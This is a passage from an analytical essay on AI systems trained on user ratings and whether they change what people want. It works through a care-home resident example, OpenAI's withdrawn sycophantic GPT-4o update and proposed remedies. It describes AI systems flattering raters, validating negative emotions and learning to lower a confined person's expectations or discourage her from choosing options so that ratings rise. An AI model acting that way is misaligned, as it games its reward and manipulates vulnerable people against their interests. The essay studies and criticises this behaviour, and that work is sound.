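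| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment, provided the system does not alter how her reward function develops | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, with no weight on later steps | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still push her away from that version |
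| ParetoUD | Every version of her the system could bring about | May permit nothing except inaction |

The natural shifts and constrained objectives both rely on a forecast of how the person would change if the system did nothing. That makes them risky for people in confinement. If the resident would stay hopeful by herself, the system would widen her options under both objectives. But people who are stuck with something sometimes come to accept it without any help. Suppose she would have resigned herself by the second month anyway. Under the natural shifts objective, the system would widen her options for one month and discourage her from then on. The constrained objective would rule out the first month of outings too, since keeping her hopeful would count as influence. The system would have to leave her alone until she gave up, and could then get ratings of 8 by telling her that giving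 up was right.

Under this definition, a system has influenced someone only if her reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. If the locked door discourages her and the system does nothing, the system has not influenced her.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, has two parts. The first, unambiguous desirability (the "UD"), requires a plan to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. The second has the system choose, from the plans that pass, one for which no other passing plan does better by one reward function without doing worse by another. In the care home, widening the resident's options fails because the resigned resident prefers to be left alone (7 to 5), and lowering her expectations fails because the hopeful resident prefers to be left alone (5 to 3). On these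 numbers no mixture of the two passes either, so the system does nothing.

These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the company knows how the person would rate everything in every cognitive state, which no company does. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because a person's different selves would still disagree even if the company knew all of them perfectly. That seems right, but a company could still do much better or worse than the examples suggest. The researchers are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of how to do it.

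### What happened with GPT-4o

Real training methods do not match these objectives exactly. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken the usual form of RLHF for language models to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model could therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

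In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

User ratings played a part at two stages. In training, OpenAI added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem.

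The second stage was the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared it with the existing version on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the new model, and it generally scored well on OpenAI's internal tests. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model based on the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

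This is good evidence that ratings can mislead a company, because OpenAI had a financial interest in the release and still reversed it. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not report results for a version with the other changes but without the thumbs-up signal. It also gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how users fared afterwards. The episode does not show that the model changed what people wanted, since they may have liked flattery all along.

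The more worrying possibility for someone with few options is that an agreeable system will agree with her low expectations. Suppose a resident tells the voice system that she has given up asking to go out. It could call that wise, or offer to find out who decides about outings. If she gives the first reply a thumbs up and finds the second tiresome, training on her ratings will make the system tell her more often that she was right to give up.

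OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users tire of, but not with the resident's case, because her long-term satisfaction is highest if the system lowers her expectations. The company's later promises suit her case better. They include blocking a release because of testers' misgivings even when users like the model.

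### Approval and later welfare

Ideally, researchers would test whether training on ratings harms people by randomly assigning participants to a system trained on ratings or to the same system without that training, then tracking their welfare for months. The available evidence covers only parts of this. Kirk and colleagues' trial of AI companions tracked people's health for a month, but the researchers set the models' warmth themselves, so the trial can't show what training on ratings would have done.

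*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported higher well-being. They had presumably been using Facebook because they wanted to, so their use was a poor guide to its effect on them. But the study measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, not of any objective its engineers had used to train its systems.

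Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, which found that changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This supports one step in the argument, that a system can change how people respond without trying to persuade them. But with so many users, researchers could detect a shift too small to matter to any one user.

Everyone in these studies could leave. When a bored ChatGPT user stops coming back, the company loses a customer and learns that something is wrong. A resident with the voice system in their room can't get away from it as easily.

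### Shorter horizons

A system that counts only one month of ratings is not rewarded for lowering a hopeful resident's expectations, because doing so would reduce that month's rating from 6 to 3. Carroll and colleagues explain that shortening the horizon helps because it rules out kinds of influence that take longer than the horizon and leaves less time to benefit from other kinds.

It can also hide long-term costs. In another of their examples, clickbait is better for a user in the moment but makes her trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead always picks the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead doesn't. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

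The best plans for people with few options often start badly. Suppose the system could help the resident move to her daughter's house. She would rate each of the two months of forms and arguments 3, and every later month 9. Over H months, her ratings would total 9H − 12, provided H is at least 2.

| Months counted | Widening her options | Lowering her expectations | Moving out |
|---|---|---|---|
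| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 19 | 15 |
| 7 | 42 | 51 | 51 |
| 8 | 48 | 59 | 60 |

With a horizon of one or two months, the system arranges outings. With three to six months, it discourages her. At seven months, discouraging her and moving her out score equally, and from eight months it moves her out. Neither a shorter nor a longer horizon is always safer, and a company would need to know these thresholds in advance to choose well.

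It may also be hard to tell what time span a system has been optimized for. If the company trains ten versions to maximize one month of ratings and keeps the one with the best ratings after a year, it could end up with a version that discourages people, even though no version planned beyond a month.

Training the system to raise only short-term ratings would not help a resident who was already confined and content. She would give this month a rating of 8 if the system told her she was right to stay in and 5 if it arranged an outing, so it would reassure her and leave her resigned to staying in.

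### Limits on how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will change what people want and tries to limit how they do so. Kanwal and Tran call these limits "meta-preferences", a word that usually means a person's preferences about her own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. Here the designers set the limits, and only some of them depend on what the person would approve of. Within the limits, the system tries to raise an estimate of the person's true well-being, which includes both objective goods and the satisfaction of her preferences.

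There are five limits, and a contented but confined resident could pass all of them.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values. A resident who longs to go out but can't be bothered to ask has such a conflict. Resignation might end it by removing the longing, which would count in the system's favor. But if she still values her independence while refusing every outing, the test could detect a problem.

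*Reflective endorsement* requires that, looking back at the end, she does not reject what happened. The resigned resident approves, for the same reason that her first month scores an 8 under final reward.

*Bounded influence* compares the resident's preferences each month with what they would have been under some baseline, and limits both the gap in any one month and the sum of the gaps. Suppose the baseline is no intervention, and that without it her wish to go out, from 0 to 10, would fall from 8 to 2 over a year. A system that did nothing would have a gap of zero, while one that kept her wish at 8 would have a gap of 6 by the end of the year and might break the limit. Kanwal and Tran concede that this baseline is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They allow other baselines, and suggest that an AI tutor could be compared with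 a human one. A company could compare its system with a good social worker, who would keep asking the resident what she wanted. The test would then be useful, but most of the effort would go into deciding what a good social worker does.

*Epistemic integrity* means that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. For example, it must not tell her that no council ever pays for care at home. But if she already believes this, the system is allowed but not required to correct her, so it could leave her resigned because of that false belief.

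*Empowerment under uncertainty* would have the system protect her future options when it is unsure what she wants or when her preferences conflict or keep changing. This comes closest to what a confined person needs. But a thoroughly resigned resident gives the same clear answer every time. The more she has given up, the more certain the system will be about what she wants, and the less this limit will protect her options.

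Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a starting point. They have not tested it on people, and they leave open how to measure most of its quantities, including how far someone's preferences have moved. The five limits alone would not make a company notice a resident's confinement, but it could notice if it estimated well-being partly from objective measures, such as how often she went outside.

### Standards for a role

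A good social worker tells a client about her options whether or not the client seems content. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should likewise follow standards suited to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standards for that job. They also argue that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards.

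This could protect the resident without anyone having to decide whether her contentment is real. Even if she rated her life 8 every month, the standards for the voice system might require it to tell her privately once a year about other places she could live, pass on any request to go out, and never discourage her from complaining.

The outcome depends largely on which role the company chooses and who negotiates the standards. If the voice system's role is "companion", its standards might cover only kindness and good conversation. Care home owners and worried relatives may prefer residents who don't ask to leave, and residents who have resigned themselves may not push for anything better. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a review of these debates, Li (2026) warns that participation puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, so the result may depend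 on their means of doing so. People behind a keypad door have fewer means than most. Independent advocates could speak for them, but the advocates would have to judge what residents would want if they had not given up.

Standards also have to remain effective during training. If the company requires the system to tell residents their options but still rewards high ratings, the system could learn to present the options in a way that discourages everyone from choosing them. The company would need to check what residents understood.

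### Richer models of value

The resident might stop asking to go out because she has made friends and prefers their company, or because a nurse sighs whenever she asks. Her choices look the same in both cases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general weakness of preferences, which record what someone chose but not why. It calls for AI systems and institutions to use "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to distinguish a change that a person would endorse after reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation.

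They suggest that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or adds something the first one left out. Suppose the resident used to think a good day meant being outdoors, and now thinks company matters too, which she had missed before. If she used to value going where she liked and now values being no trouble to anyone, it is harder to say what mistake the new value corrects. A system that recorded her reasons could at least flag the second change for someone to review.

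The most developed method they describe, Moral Graph Elicitation, interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice, then asks which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This agreement is impressive given that the subjects included abortion, but it doesn't show that the method can identify values people adopted under pressure. For example, a resident who learned under pressure to be no trouble could sincerely describe that as her value in an interview and give good reasons for it.

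Another proposal they discuss would define the benefits of AI assistance by people's capabilities, as Sen and Nussbaum suggested for governments. Of the four remedies, only this one would directly capture the resident's confinement, because it would record that she can't leave the building, whatever she says about it. It would also face the familiar objection that somebody has to choose which capabilities count. A badly chosen list could lead the system to treat a contented disabled man as a problem to solve.

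Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They want to change institutions as well as AI systems, which matters here because a voice system that understood the resident's values very well still couldn't unlock the door, and the home might switch it off if it made residents restless.

### The case for deferring to her

All four remedies give someone other than the resident some say over which changes in her are acceptable, even if only by choosing the time horizon. The alternative is for the system to do what she wants now. One argument for this is that if the system instead follows the hopes she had when she arrived two years ago, she has to sit through outings that she finds tiring now that she is resigned.

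Anyone who overrules her must rely on a theory of what she really wants, and that theory could be wrong. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that a system built to infer people's "true" values without principled constraints may project arbitrary interpretations onto them. Disabled people would have good reason to object to a machine in the bedroom designed to dismiss their contentment as adaptation, and a mistake in its design would affect thousands of people at once.

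People also change their minds for good reasons. Someone who starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought may later question them, and a system that served only his original preferences would hinder that change. Giving authority to his current preferences lets him leave those patterns behind.

Deferring to someone's current preferences is different from training a system to raise her future ratings. If the resident asks to stay in today, the system can cancel the outing without being rewarded for making her ask again tomorrow. A company could let residents direct the system while keeping their later ratings out of its training. This would remove much of the system's incentive to influence residents, although it might still learn to please them in the moment.

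Deferring to her works poorly when she doesn't know what she could ask for or doesn't dare to ask. But the system can tell her that the council pays for carers, make sure that staff don't overhear, and still leave the decision to her. If she then says she would rather not hear about it again, there is a strong case for dropping the subject.

Her wishes at different times can also conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order some. If the assistant always obeys the latest request, she cannot commit herself in advance. A resident might similarly tell the system in her first week, "Keep asking me to go out, even if I stop wanting to," and two years later tell it to stop asking. It could remind her of her earlier request, offer her one outing, and then do as she says.
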